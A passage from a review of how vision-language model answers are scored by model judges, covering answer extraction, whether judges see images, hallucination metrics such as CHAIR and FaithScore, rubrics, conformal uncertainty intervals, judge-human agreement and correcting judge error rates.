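| Qwen3-2B | 99% | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 97% | 95.9% | 92.8% |
| VARCO2-14B | 97% | 94.8% | 92.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 95% | 93.7% | 89.2% |
| Qwen3-32B-Thinking | 93% | 92.5% | 49.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 91% | 88.0% | 32.6% |

The 88–98% agreement in the third column can't be compared directly with *VISTAQA*'s kappas of 0.84 and 0.86, because the two measures are on different scales. Qwen3-2B answered about 14% of the full benchmark correctly. If the sample was similar, a scorer that rejected everything would have agreed with people on about 86% of that model's responses. If the judge also accepted as many answers as people did, 98% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.92. For Qwen3-30B-Thinking, which got about 35% right, 88% agreement corresponds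 to only about 0.74. These rough estimates suggest that the judge was noticeably less reliable on long reasoning.

The last column strongly supports extracting the answer first. The two "Thinking" models write out long reasoning, and 22–31% of their sampled responses had no complete final answer. On those unfinished responses, judging the whole text agreed with people in only 15–20% of cases, compared with 95–100% for judging the extracted answer. This is probably because the reasoning mentions the right answer somewhere, even though the model never gives it as a final answer. The gap was also large on finished responses from Qwen3-30B-Thinking, where agreement was 72.9% with the extracted answer and 34.7% with the whole text.

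Some errors remain after extraction. In multiple-choice questions, a model sometimes wrote out the right option instead of its number, and the judge could mark that as wrong. A string rule can make the same mistake, so even with a language model as judge, the prompt still needs to specify which forms of an answer count as correct.

### Whether the judge should see the image

Most of the judges above read only text, whereas people checking an answer normally look at the picture. The references already contain much of the information in the picture, because the annotators who wrote them had seen it. Mañas and colleagues needed the image for only 12 of 100 answers, which supports leaving it out, at least when there are several references.

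Giving LAVE a written description of the image hardly changed the overall correlation, which rose from 66.7 to 66.9. The correlation rose from 61.6 to 63.5 for BLIP-2 on VG-QA, where each question has one reference, but fell from 74.8 to 71.3 for a version of BLIP on VQA v2. These results are weak evidence about current judges, which can take the image itself as input, because a general description may leave out the detail a question is about, such as the colour of one car in a street.

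In *Where Does the Answer Come From?*, Wang, Choi and colleagues (2026) show the judge an image as well as the reference answer. Their benchmark has 122 questions about traffic conflicts, such as why a situation is risky or what another driver is likely to do. Six cameras on a car recorded each scene, and the benchmark tests whether a model can identify the camera that shows the evidence. The judge for free-form answers mainly checks whether the answer means the same as the reference, but it must also reject a matching answer if the image clearly doesn't support it.

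When the test gives the model only the right camera view, the judge receives that view too, but when the model has to choose among the six views, the judge receives whichever one the model chose. A model that answers correctly but picks the wrong camera can therefore lose the mark for its answer as well. This makes little difference to the benchmark's combined score, which requires both to be right. It would matter if someone reported answer accuracy alone, because that figure would partly measure the choice of camera.

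The extra condition may also explain part of a large gap in scores between answer formats. With the right view supplied, Claude scored 89.3% on multiple-choice questions and 73.0% on free-form ones, and InternVL3 scored 82.0% and 40.2%. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to mistakes models make when writing freely. But only the free-form answers had to satisfy the judge, and a single frame may not show whether a car is braking or what would happen if it turned. The paper reports no human check of the judge, so it is unclear how much the judge contributes to the gap.

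Wang and colleagues' rules let a judge use the image to reject an answer that matches a reference, but don't explicitly let it use the image to accept a correct answer missing from the references. The table compares three kinds of judge on invented cases.

| Question and reference | Answer | What the picture shows | Text only | Image can only reject | Image can reject or accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
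| What is on the table? "cup" | a spoon | a cup and a spoon | rejects | rejects | accepts |
| What animal is this? "dog" | a Samoyed | a poodle | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| What does the sign say? "Exit 14" | Exit 14 | the sign, in tiny letters | accepts | may reject | may reject |

In the first case, the annotators missed a valid answer, and only the last judge scores it correctly. The third case shows the risk of using an image, because a judge that can't read the sign may reject an answer that agrees with a careful annotator. A judge that is worse at reading images than the model it scores could make this mistake often, and would lower the best models' scores the most.

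For questions about printed text with good references, a text-only judge is therefore the safer choice. Showing the judge the image is more useful when a question has several valid answers but only one reference, or when an answer adds detail that the reference doesn't contain. Evaluators could save money and avoid some new errors by showing the image only in those cases.

The people whose grades are used to test the judge need to see the image too. Chandak and colleagues' graders could rely on the references because each question was text-only and had one right answer. If people graded answers about photographs without seeing the images, they would wrongly reject the spoon and accept the Samoyed, and a text-only judge that made the same mistakes would agree with them perfectly.

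## Scoring descriptions and other long answers

A judge can compare "a spoon" with "cup" because both answers are short. But a request to describe a photograph, explain a joke or advise on a repair has no short reference answer. A response of several sentences can also be partly right and partly wrong, so the evaluator has to decide what to count.

Suppose a photograph shows a woman in a red coat standing at a bus stop and talking on her phone. A brown dog lies at her feet, and a bicycle leans against the shelter. There is no bench. A model writes: "A woman in a red coat is talking on her phone. She is sitting on a bench. A brown dog is lying at her feet." The table shows four ways of scoring this description, using an invented checklist and rating.

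| Method | What the scorer counts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Object list (CHAIR) | 1 of 4 listed objects is absent from the photograph | 0.25 (lower is better) |
| Single claims (FaithScore) | 9 of 11 claims are true | 0.82 |
| Checklist | 2 of 3 required points are present | 0.67 |
| Overall rating | a judge's impression, from 1 to 5 | perhaps 3 or 4 |

### Counting invented objects

CHAIR counts objects that a caption mentions but the picture doesn't contain, which researchers call hallucinated objects. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, define two versions:

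CHAIRi = invented objects mentioned / all objects mentioned

CHAIRs = captions with at least one invented object / all captions

The description above mentions a person, a phone, a bench and a dog, so its CHAIRi is 1/4. It also counts as one faulty caption under CHAIRs.

A program finds the objects by searching the text for 80 categories from COCO, a collection of labelled photographs. It makes each word singular and uses a list of synonyms, so "player" counts as "person". An object counts as present in the picture if COCO's labels include it or a person mentioned it in a caption. Both sources are necessary because COCO labels dining tables but not coffee tables, and people leave many objects out of their captions.

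CHAIRi misses invented objects that aren't on its fixed word list. If the model had invented a fountain instead of a bench, the score would be 0/3, which is perfect. The score also wouldn't change if the coat were really blue or the dog were standing. Like containment, CHAIRi doesn't account for negation, so "there is no bench" counts as an invented bench. "At a bus stop" could also count as mentioning a bus, unless the phrase is listed as an exception. The original program has such exceptions for phrases like "hot dog".

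In 2018, when captions averaged about nine words, between 7.4% and 17.7% of them contained an invented object, depending on the model. Older metrics often failed to penalise these mistakes. For an image of a woman on her phone, a caption that invented a bench got a CIDEr score of 0.87, while a correct caption got 0.54. Training another model to raise its CIDEr score increased its share of captions with invented objects from 8.4% to 13.6%. Adding CHAIR, which measures invented objects, to CIDEr only modestly improved predictions of which captions people preferred, raising the correlation with human ratings from 0.28 to 0.32.

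Researchers still use CHAIR, now on much longer texts. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) asks models to describe each image in detail and allows up to 512 tokens. Length has a large effect on CHAIRs. If every object mentioned had a 5% chance of being invented, about 10% of captions with two objects would contain an invented object, compared with 64% of captions with 20 objects. A model can therefore improve its CHAIRs by writing less.

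Neither version penalises omissions, so the caption "A woman" would score a perfect 0. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) also reports recall, the share of labelled objects that the caption mentions. The bus stop description leaves out the bicycle, so its recall would be 3/4.

### Checking one claim at a time

FaithScore extends the check from objects to colours, numbers and relations. Jing, Li and colleagues (2023), in *FAITHSCORE*, describe three steps:

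1. ChatGPT splits the answer at its punctuation and labels each piece as descriptive or analytical. Analytical pieces, such as "she is probably waiting for a friend", go no further.
2. ChatGPT breaks the descriptive pieces into atomic facts, which are claims too small to divide.
3. A multimodal model looks at the image and decides whether it supports each claim.

FaithScore = supported claims / all claims checked

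The first sentence about the bus stop contains six claims: there is a woman, there is a coat, there is a phone, the coat is red, the woman is wearing it, and she is talking on the phone. The second contains two claims, that there is a bench and that the woman is sitting on it, and both are false. The third contains three true claims about the dog. The score is therefore 9/11, and both false claims come from one invented object.

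To test FaithScore, annotators corrected ChatGPT's lists of claims for 180 answers from two 2023 models and marked each claim as true or false. FaithScore's Pearson correlation with the human scores was 0.48, compared with 0.17 for CHAIR. CHAIR found an average of 2.4 objects per answer, while the annotators found 11.3 claims.

The comparison favours FaithScore because the human scores were also based on the share of false claims. An answer got 5 if no claims were false, 4 if fewer than a third were, and 1 if all of them were. The 0.48 therefore measures how well the software carries out this procedure, not whether people judge descriptions by the share of true claims.

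Most of the remaining error seems to come from the last step. With the annotators' own lists of claims, the correlation rose only to 0.58. The best checking model, LLaVA-1.5, judged 85% of claims correctly, so it would misjudge one or two of the 11 claims about the bus stop. Jing and colleagues also used LLaVA-1.5 to check the answers of six open models, including LLaVA-1.5 itself, which came first. That ranking may be right, but a model could easily repeat a mistake when it checks its own description.

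FaithScore doesn't penalise omissions because it divides the number of true claims by the number of claims in the answer. "There is a woman" scores 100%. Adding five obvious but true claims to the bus stop description would raise its score from 82% (9/11) to 88% (14/16). Jing and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest reporting the average length of answers next to the score. This would show when a model's answers are very short, but not when they describe the background at length and leave out the main subject.

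FaithScore is also unsuited to explanations and advice because it does not score analytical content, which made up nearly half of the pieces in the test answers. A model could describe a broken bicycle accurately, recommend a dangerous repair and still score 100%.

### Criteria written for each question

Evaluators can instead write down what a good answer to each question needs. For *MLLM-Bench*, Ge, Chen and colleagues (2023) had volunteers write one to three criteria for each of 420 questions about images. Some criteria give an exact answer, such as the row and column of a cactus. Others give a range, such as 165 to 175 cm for the estimated height of a woman pictured between two famously tall basketball players. Still others are broader guidelines for the judge, such as checking whether the answer takes flooded paths into account.

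The judge, GPT-4V, receives the image, the question, these criteria and two answers. It chooses the better answer overall, without adding up marks for the criteria, or reports that it can't decide. One answer always comes from LLaVA-v1.5-13B, the anchor model. A model's win rate is the share of questions on which it beats the anchor.

This win rate treats ties as losses, which makes the published ranking misleading. ALLaVA-3B-Longer beat the anchor on 179 questions, lost on 121 and tied on 120. Its win rate is 0.43, so the ranking places it below the anchor, which is assigned 0.50. If a tie counted as half a win, ALLaVA would score 0.57 and rank above the anchor.

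Four volunteers compared 252 pairs of answers, and GPT-4V agreed with their majority verdict 82.8% of the time without criteria and 88.0% with them, a gain of about 13 pairs. For a text-only GPT-4 that received a written caption instead of the image, adding criteria slightly lowered agreement, from 81.2% to 80.5%. These results are dated, since all the models involved are from 2024 or earlier, but they suggest that criteria are most useful when the judge can check them against the picture.

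*What Users Leave Unsaid* (Choi, Son and colleagues, 2026) uses a rubric, a checklist on which each item is marked separately. Its benchmark, HAERAE-Vision, contains 653 questions that people posted with pictures on Korean websites. In one, a dog has torn off a strip of wood-grain trim and the owner asks where to buy more. An answer earns a mark for calling the part a wooden skirting board and another for recommending an online search for that name.

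A language model drafted each checklist from an answer posted on the website, with instructions to include only what a correct response needs. Seven Korean speakers then checked and revised the drafts. GPT-5 Mini marks each item as met (1), partly met (0.5) or not met (0), and has to quote a line from the response as evidence.

question score = sum of item marks / number of items

benchmark score = average of the question scores

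Marks of 1, 0.5 and 0 on a three-item checklist average to a question score of 0.5. Every question counts equally, so an item on a two-item checklist is worth 2.5 times as much as an item on a five-item checklist.

Weighting all of a question's criteria equally can give a dangerous answer a high score. One MLLM-Bench question shows a poisonous mushroom and asks what it is and whether it is edible. The criteria are to name the species, to warn that it isn't edible, and to rely on its visible features. If an evaluator averaged these like a HAERAE-Vision checklist, an answer that correctly named the mushroom from its appearance but recommended eating it would get 2/3. A rubric for such questions needs at least one criterion that reduces the whole score to zero if the answer fails it.

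Checklists can miss invented details, nearly the opposite of FaithScore's weakness, which is missing omissions. If the checklist for the bus stop image requires the woman on her phone, the dog and the bus stop, the description loses a third of its marks for omitting the bus stop and none for inventing the bench. A long answer can also gain marks by offering several diagnoses, unless a checklist item forbids it. Because each checklist comes from one person's answer, a different repair that works equally well may earn no marks.

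Scores also depend on whether the question makes clear what the checklist requires. GPT-5 scored 48.0% on the original questions and 57.6% after Choi and colleagues rewrote them to state what users had left implicit. The researchers attribute the gain to clearer questions, which probably explain most of it. But some rewrites also named the game shown in the picture, so the model no longer had to recognise it.

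Four recent judges marked the same 250 responses very similarly, with correlations between 0.86 and 0.90. The correlation with human judgments was 0.82, but the people rated how appropriate GPT-5 Mini's decisions were instead of marking the responses independently, so those decisions may have influenced their ratings. The sample also contained equal numbers of low-, middle- and high-scoring responses, which tends to raise correlations.

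### Overall ratings and preferences

A single overall rating takes less work to set up, since nobody has to write criteria. *MM-Vet* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses one prompt to score answers to 218 questions that range from equations to jokes. GPT-4 receives the question, a reference answer and the model's answer, and returns a score from 0.0 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1. The benchmark score is the average of these scores, multiplied by 100.

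Seven worked examples show GPT-4 how to award partial credit. If an equation has the solutions −1 and −5, giving only one of them scores 0.5. The answer "−5 or 5" also scores 0.5, so including the wrong solution does not lower the score. A vague explanation of a joke about Iceland and Greenland scores 0.4, and a full one scores 1.0.

Like other text-only judges, GPT-4 could easily miss the invented bench if the stored answer were "a woman waits for a bus with her dog". GPT-4's scores also varied between runs, so Yu and colleagues graded every answer five times. Repetition reduces this random variation but can't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time.

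In *MLLM-as-a-Judge*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave model judges the image but no reference answer. They took questions from 14 datasets and tested the judges on three tasks: rating one answer from 1 to 5, choosing the better of two, and ranking several. Six of the paper's authors supplied the human judgments.

| Judge | Ratings, correlation with people | Pairs, ties allowed | Pairs, ties excluded |
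|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 0.490 | 63.6% | 77.3% |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 0.304 | 50.9% | 61.5% |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 0.184 | 46.0% | 64.8% |

Gemini scored most answers around 4 and rarely gave a 1 or 2. The researchers conclude that judges are better at comparing answers than at rating them. That is probably right for GPT-4V, but comparing its correlation directly with its accuracy exaggerates the difference, because chance performance is a correlation of 0 but an accuracy of 50%. If ratings followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.49 would put about 66% of random pairs in the right order, so the fairer comparison for GPT-4V is 66% for rating against 77% for comparing.

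These judges are also several generations old. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) lists newer tests of judges, which add harder cases, expert subjects, video and sound, but argues that existing work still hasn't critically examined how reliable the judges are.

### How uncertain a single rating is

A judge model's rating of 4 doesn't show how far a person's rating might differ from it. In *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) measured this uncertainty for three newer judges, using 5,717 answers from Chen and colleagues' collection, each with one person's rating from 1 to 5.

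Their method, conformal prediction, uses known errors to put an interval around each new prediction. In its simplest form, the evaluator compares predicted and human ratings on one set of answers and finds the error q that 90% of the predictions don't exceed. The interval for a new answer is

[prediction − q, prediction + q]

If q is 1.5 and the prediction is 3.4, the interval runs from 1.9 to 4.9. When the old and new answers come from randomly splitting one collection, about 90% of these intervals contain the human rating.

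The study's main version also lets the width vary from answer to answer. Just before a judge writes its rating, it assigns a probability to each of the digits 1 to 5. A small neural network learns from half of the answers to predict human ratings from these probabilities. For each answer in the other half, the interval covers the ratings that are likely enough, according to the network, to meet the 90% target. The researchers repeated this with ten random splits.

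The table gives the average interval width for two of the judges. The full scale runs from 1 to 5, so its width is 4.

| Source of the questions | Width, LLaVA-Critic | Width, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Correlation with people, LLaVA-Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| AesBench (image aesthetics) | 2.08 | 2.14 | 0.40 |
| MM-Vet (mixed skills) | 2.18 | 2.29 | 0.26 |
| WIT (Wikipedia images) | 2.38 | 2.39 | 0.16 |
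| COCO (everyday photographs) | 2.43 | 2.40 | 0.36 |
| Mind2Web (web pages) | 2.69 | 2.92 | 0.27 |
| Conceptual Captions (web images) | 2.70 | 2.80 | 0.36 |
| TextVQA (text in photographs) | 2.81 | 2.33 | 0.39 |
| LLaVA-Bench (open questions) | 2.92 | 2.91 | 0.24 |
| VisIT-Bench (instructions) | 2.96 | 2.85 | 0.35 |
| ChartQA (charts) | 3.08 | 2.83 | 0.51 |
| ScienceQA (science questions) | 3.27 | 2.77 | 0.26 |
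| MathVista (mathematics) | 3.37 | 3.39 | 0.38 |
| DiffusionDB (AI-generated images) | 3.41 | 3.38 | 0.09 |
| InfographicVQA (infographics) | 3.50 | 2.93 | 0.41 |
| All | 3.05 | 2.85 | 0.40 |

LLaVA-Critic's intervals cover 52% of the scale for aesthetics and 88% for infographics. (The paper's abstract gives about 40% and 70% because it divides the interval width by 5 instead of 4.) The third judge, Phi-4, had an average width of 3.13. After LLaVA-Critic's intervals were adjusted to end on whole ratings, about 69% of them ran from 1 to 5 and so ruled out no rating. Combining all three judges gave an average width of 3.14, wider than Gemini's alone.

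These results look even weaker when compared with fixed predictions that use no judge. People gave 88.8% of the answers a rating from 2 to 5, so always predicting "2 to 5" gives a width of 3 and comes close to the 90% target. The judges matched the human rating exactly on 32–34% of answers, while always answering 4 would match on 31% and be within one point on 76.4%, slightly more often than any of the three judges.

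The 90% target holds only on average. For answers that people rated 1, which an evaluator most needs to catch, LLaVA-Critic's unadjusted intervals contained the human rating 53% of the time.

Kumar and colleagues recommend using absolute scores where intervals are narrow, and rankings or pairwise comparisons where they are wide. Their main example is ChartQA, where LLaVA-Critic has its highest correlation but a wide interval. But a narrow interval doesn't prove that the judge is good. On WIT, the intervals are fairly narrow although the correlation is only 0.16, probably because people gave most of those answers similar ratings.

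The title's claim that judges can rank is also generous. By the same bell-curve approximation, judges with the three overall correlations found here, 0.30 to 0.46, would order only 60–65% of random pairs correctly. These pairs mix answers to different questions, and the study didn't ask the judges to compare two answers directly.

On Polaris, a set of 8,726 captions each rated by several people, the same method gave LLaVA-Critic an average width of only 0.68 and a correlation of 0.91. The researchers attribute this to a clearer task and more reliable human ratings, but two other factors complicate that explanation. First, the published accuracies imply that at least 47% of the captions had the lowest rating. LLaVA-Critic identified 99.6% of those but was right about only 28% of the captions with the highest rating. Second, the width also depends on the judge, since Phi-4 had a width of 3.60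 on a sample from the same dataset.

### What happens when ratings are averaged

An average can still be useful when the intervals for single answers are wide. If a judge's errors were random and typically about 1.3 points, the average over 400 answers would typically be off by only 0.065. However, all three judges repeatedly rated poor answers too high and excellent ones too low, and errors that repeat in the same direction don't cancel.

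| Human rating | LLaVA-Critic's average | Phi-4's average | Gemini's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.73 | 2.98 | 1.89 |
| 3 | 3.79 | 3.34 | 3.23 |
| 5 | 4.26 | 3.96 | 4.13 |

When human ratings of two answers differ by four points, LLaVA-Critic's scores differ by 1.5 points and Phi-4's by 1.0. Some of this shrinkage may come from noise in the human ratings, since only one person rated each answer.

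The errors can also reverse a ranking. Suppose people give 45% of model A's answers a 1 and the rest a 5, and give all of model B's answers a 3. A averages 3.2 and B averages 3.0. With LLaVA-Critic's typical errors, A would average 3.57 and B 3.79, so B would rank higher. A larger test would make this wrong result look more certain. Evaluators can correct for such errors if they have enough human ratings, but the correction has to allow for differences between models.

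### Whether an ordering is enough

A more basic objection is that these ratings don't measure anything. A length in centimetres has a unit, and the step from 1 to 2 is the same size as the step from 4 to 5. Nobody has shown that ratings of answers have a unit or equal steps. Kumar and colleagues prompted the judge to weigh relevance, accuracy, comprehensiveness, creativity and detail, without specifying how much each should count. Judges also use the scale differently. Phi-4 gave a 4 to more than half of the answers that people rated 5, while Gemini gave a 5 to 64% of them.

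Averaging treats the steps between ratings as equal. If model A gets two 3s and model B gets a 1 and a 5, both average 3. But if the step from 4 to 5 is worth twice as much as the others, B's ratings are worth 1 and 6, and B wins with an average of 3.5. If ratings show only order, a lead such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 71.8 over GPT-4o's 71.0 on *MM-Vet v2* (2024) doesn't measure how much better Claude's answers are.

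The usual reply is that people choosing between models only need to know which is better. The judge and the questions are the same for every model, and direct comparisons don't require equal steps between scores. There is some evidence that these rankings are stable. When Ge and colleagues used Claude 3 Opus instead of GPT-4V to judge some of the models they tested, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.95.

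As with right-or-wrong scoring, judge errors that affect both models equally shrink a lead without reversing it. If model A gives the better answer to 60% of questions and the judge picks the better answer 65% of the time, the judge will prefer A on 53% of questions, and a test of 1,000 questions would barely distinguish that from a tie. A judge that prefers longer answers, however, could reverse the order.

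The reply is convincing for choosing between models that differ widely in quality, but ranking them doesn't establish whether the better one is good enough. Two models estimated the height of the woman between the basketball players, one at about 3 feet and the other at about 5 feet or less. The second answer wins in Ge and colleagues' sample verdict, but 5 feet is 152 cm, so both answers fail the criterion of 165 to 175 cm.

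## Testing a judge against people and correcting its errors

Researchers who use a judge often defend its scores by reporting how well it agreed with people on a sample of answers. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. The judge agreed with people on the sample.
2. The sample resembles the benchmark.
3. The people were right.
4. The judge's errors fall equally on all models.
5. The judge stays the same.

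If all five premises hold, the judge ranks the models much as people would. An agreement figure supports only the first, and some published figures don't measure agreement with people.

### Three things called reliability

A judge's scores can agree with its own repeat scores for the same answers, with another judge's scores, or with scores from people. Only agreement with people supports the first premise.

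In *LogiScope-VQA*, a benchmark about warehouse hazards, Zhou, Yin and colleagues (2026) measured two of these on the same 100 open questions. The judge graded each answer three times, with a setting that lets its output vary, and its verdicts matched in over 93% of cases. It agreed with human experts in over 87%, a figure confusingly labeled "inter-judge". Consistency is weak evidence of accuracy, because a judge that accepted every answer would be perfectly consistent. Agreement with experts is the relevant measure, but with 100 questions it has a margin of error of about ±6.6 percentage points. The paper's claim that the results prove the judge is aligned with human judgment is too strong, because the judge disagreed with the experts on about one answer in eight.

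Near-perfect agreement between two judges doesn't show that either is right. *Faithful GRPO* (Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues, 2026) used the small model Qwen3-4B to compare answers with references on seven benchmarks of spatial reasoning. GPT-5 then graded all the answers again, and the two judges agreed with a kappa of 0.997. This is a good reason to use the small judge, which grades about 6,300 answers in a minute. But if two judges make the same 10 mistakes on 100 answers, they agree with each other on all 100 and with people on only 90. Shared mistakes are probably rare here, since the judge mostly has to match answers such as "a car" and "car", but only a human check could confirm that. The paper mentions a human check of a different judge, which decides whether each reasoning step fits the image, but the appendix it cites contains only the comparison with GPT-5.

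Using several judges can still help test whether a result depends on the choice of judge. *StreamClarify* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about streaming video and asks a clarifying question when it is uncertain. Three judges graded the same answers to 302 questions.

| Judge | Without clarification | With clarification | Gain in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 22.5% | 30.8% | 8.3 (4.2 to 12.5) |
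| GPT-5 | 20.5% | 31.1% | 10.6 (6.5 to 14.9) |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 29.1% | 37.1% | 8.0 (3.3 to 12.8) |

Kappa between pairs of judges ranged from 0.626 to 0.845. Gemini was clearly more lenient than the other two, but the gain was similar under all three. That makes the gain fairly convincing, because a judge's leniency largely cancels when a system is compared with a variant of itself. We can't tell from the table whether the system's accuracy without clarification was closer to 20% or 29%.

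### Whether the sample resembles the benchmark

Even a random sample leaves some uncertainty. If a judge agrees with people on 95% of 250 answers, the standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05/250), or 1.4 points. The usual 95% margin is 1.96 times that, about ±2.7 points, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 92.3% to 97.7%. The margin is wider for each kind of error. If 200 of the 250 answers are correct, specificity can be estimated from only the other 50, and an estimate of 90% has a margin of ±8.3 points.

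These margins don't cover differences between the sample and the benchmark. In *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) gave the judge M-Prometheus-14B reference answers and tested it on three text-only datasets in six languages. It agreed with human reviewers on 89.8% of answers in TriviaQA (trivia questions), 81.6% in LSQA (questions about particular cultures) and 69.3% in MMMLU (a multiple-choice exam). Someone who tested this judge on TriviaQA and then used it on MMMLU would overestimate its agreement with people by about 20 percentage points.

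The best judge can also differ between measures on a single benchmark. *OVIBench* (2026), which tests how models handle interruptions while answering questions about video, compared six judges with human scores on 415 responses. The largest, Qwen3-VL-235B, was closest to the human scores on five of the six measures, but a much smaller version was closest on the other, so the benchmark uses both. This is sensible, although choosing the best of six judges on one sample slightly overstates how closely the winner matches people.

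A judge's measured agreement with people also depends on which models wrote the answers. In *KMMMU*, agreement was lower for models that write long reasoning, so a sample without them would have made the judge look better.

### Whether the people were right

If people misjudge 5% of answers, a perfect judge agrees with them on only 95%, while a judge that makes the same mistakes can reach 100%. High agreement is therefore evidence of accuracy only to the extent that the human verdicts are correct.

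People's verdicts also depend on what they are asked to decide. Yeom and colleagues' reviewers, who were the paper's authors, graded the MMMLU responses in two ways. When they considered only which option the model chose, exact match on the option letter agreed with them 98.1% of the time. When they considered the whole response, agreement fell to 85.6%, mainly because they rejected responses that had the correct option but a wrong explanation. Both ways of grading are reasonable, but a scorer can't match both when the two give different verdicts.

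Faulty questions can mislead people and judges. The reviewers also checked 144 translated versions of MMMLU questions and found major defects in 38. In 23 of these, the answer options no longer matched the originals.

### When errors differ between models

Suppose models A and B each answer 60% of questions correctly, but the judge grades A's answers more accurately, perhaps because B writes longer answers in which mistakes are harder to find.

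| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Specificity | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| Correct and accepted | 59.4% | 57.0% |
| Wrong but accepted | 0.8% | 6.0% |
| Reported score | 60.2% | 63.0% |
| Agreement with people | 98.6% | 91.0% |

B appears to lead by 2.8 points because the judge accepts more of its wrong answers. A human check that pooled equal numbers of answers from both models would show 94.8% agreement with the judge, which would reassure most readers. Evaluators can detect the problem only by measuring the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately for each model.

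Fiedler found a much larger distortion on biology questions from MMLU-Pro. Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points ahead of Qwen 2.5 7B, but two judges' raw verdicts put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Both judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from Gemma 3. The usual measure of this ability is J = sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. For the judge Mistral Large, J was 0.09 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 on Qwen 2.5's. Judges that compare short answers with good references usually do far better, so their distortions should be smaller.

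**Leniency**, a tendency to accept wrong answers, helps weak models most. On MMMLU, Yeom and colleagues' judge accepted 66.0% of answers, while the reviewers accepted 37.9%. Accuracy was 19.8 points higher on English questions than on Hindi ones under exact match, but would have been only 3.8 points higher under the judge. Going by the error rates in the human check, a judge equally lenient in both languages would probably have left a gap of roughly 10 points, so this judge seems to have been more lenient towards answers to Hindi questions. Yeom and colleagues therefore used exact match for this dataset.

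In an extreme case, *Is Your Video Language Model a Reliable Judge?* (2025) had Video-LLaVA rate 4,000 answers about videos from 1 to 5, and the model gave 3,917 of them a 4. Its agreement with a text-only judging procedure that used references was close to chance. Newer judges also differ in strictness. In *Understanding AI Evaluation Patterns* (2025), three GPT models graded the same image descriptions using the same questions. GPT-4o-mini gave the highest scores and GPT-5 the lowest. The prompt can also make a judge lenient, as with the Llama judge that accepted "car" as an answer when the reference was a particular model of Audi.

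**Keyword matching** makes a judge behave like a containment rule. Reviewers of GPT-5 Mini's verdicts for Choi and colleagues complained that it sometimes gave marks because a response used the checklist's words, even when it didn't meet the requirement. They also found it too generous to incomplete explanations. Both errors favor models that mention many possibilities.

**Length** can affect scores differently depending on the judge. *Beyond Raw Videos* (2024) found that GPT-3.5 sometimes marked answers down for giving more detail than the reference, while GPT-4 tended to score them highly. Some judges have also given credit to responses that contained no real answer.

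Two recent measurements found judges undervaluing **models from their own family**, although the common worry is that judges favour them. Yeom and colleagues' judge is a modified version of Qwen2.5-14B, and it undervalued that model's free-text answers more than any other model's. In Fiedler's biology test, Gemma 4 31B undervalued Gemma 3. These are only two cases, and Mistral Large also undervalued Gemma 3, so they don't rule out favouritism elsewhere. But they show that a family connection alone doesn't predict whether a judge will score a model too high or too low.

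### When the judge changes

Early video benchmarks relied heavily on GPT-3.5 as a judge. It compared each answer with a reference and returned a yes/no verdict and a score from 0 to 5. OpenAI released several versions of GPT-3.5, and papers often didn't specify which one they used. *Direct Preference Optimization of Video Large Multimodal Models from Language Model Reward* (2024) graded video models with three of these versions. Scores varied considerably between versions, but the ranking by average accuracy stayed fairly stable. Comparing models graded by the same version was therefore reasonably safe, but a model could seem to beat a result from an older paper just because the judge had changed.

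Rankings were less stable when researchers switched to a new generation of judge. *Beyond Raw Videos* found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could give the same system very different scores and rank systems differently. *MMBench-Video* (2024) found that GPT-3.5 tended to give higher scores than GPT-4, and that scores varied more between versions of GPT-3.5 than between versions of GPT-4. Two of the paper's authors also rated Video-LLaVA's and GPT-4o's answers to 100 questions, and GPT-3.5's scores were clearly further from their ratings than GPT-4's. *MMBench-Video* also concludes that GPT-4 grades without bias, but a check of two models' answers to 100 questions can't establish that, particularly when one of the models comes from the same company as the judge.

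A judge can also give a verdict and a score that contradict each other. *MovieChat* (2023) reports that GPT-3.5 sometimes returned "yes" with a score of 0 or "no" with a score of 5. Changing the prompt didn't help, so the researchers kept only the results in which the verdict and score agreed. This removes obvious errors, but each model's average may then cover a different set of questions.

These judges are obsolete, but companies still update and withdraw models. Evaluators can limit the problems this causes by naming the exact version of the judge and saving the answers it graded. When the judge changes, they can run the new one on answers people have already labelled, which requires no extra human work.

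### Solving for the true accuracy

If evaluators know a judge's sensitivity and specificity, they can work backwards from the reported score. Solving the formula that Lee and colleagues give for the expected score yields the true accuracy p:

p = (observed accuracy + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits this correction to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen, who used it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. For model B above, the correction gives (0.63 + 0.85 − 1)/(0.95 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.48/0.80, or 60%. For model A, it gives 0.582/0.97, also 60%, so B's false lead disappears.

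The correction can make the comparison less accurate if it applies one pair of error rates to both models. Averaging the rates for A and B gives a sensitivity of 0.97 and a specificity of 0.915. With these, A's corrected score is 58.4% and B's is 61.6%, so B's false lead grows from 2.8 points to 3.2. Fiedler found the same effect in real data. In the biology test, correcting Mistral Large's verdicts with shared rates put Gemma 3 behind by 33.0 points, even though it was ahead. The 95% interval ran from 19.4 to 49.3 points behind, so the wrong conclusion would have looked certain.

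Separate rates for each model avoid this error, but they require more human labels, and the corrected score is less precise than the raw one. The denominator of the formula is J, so a smaller J magnifies every error in the numerator. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected score:

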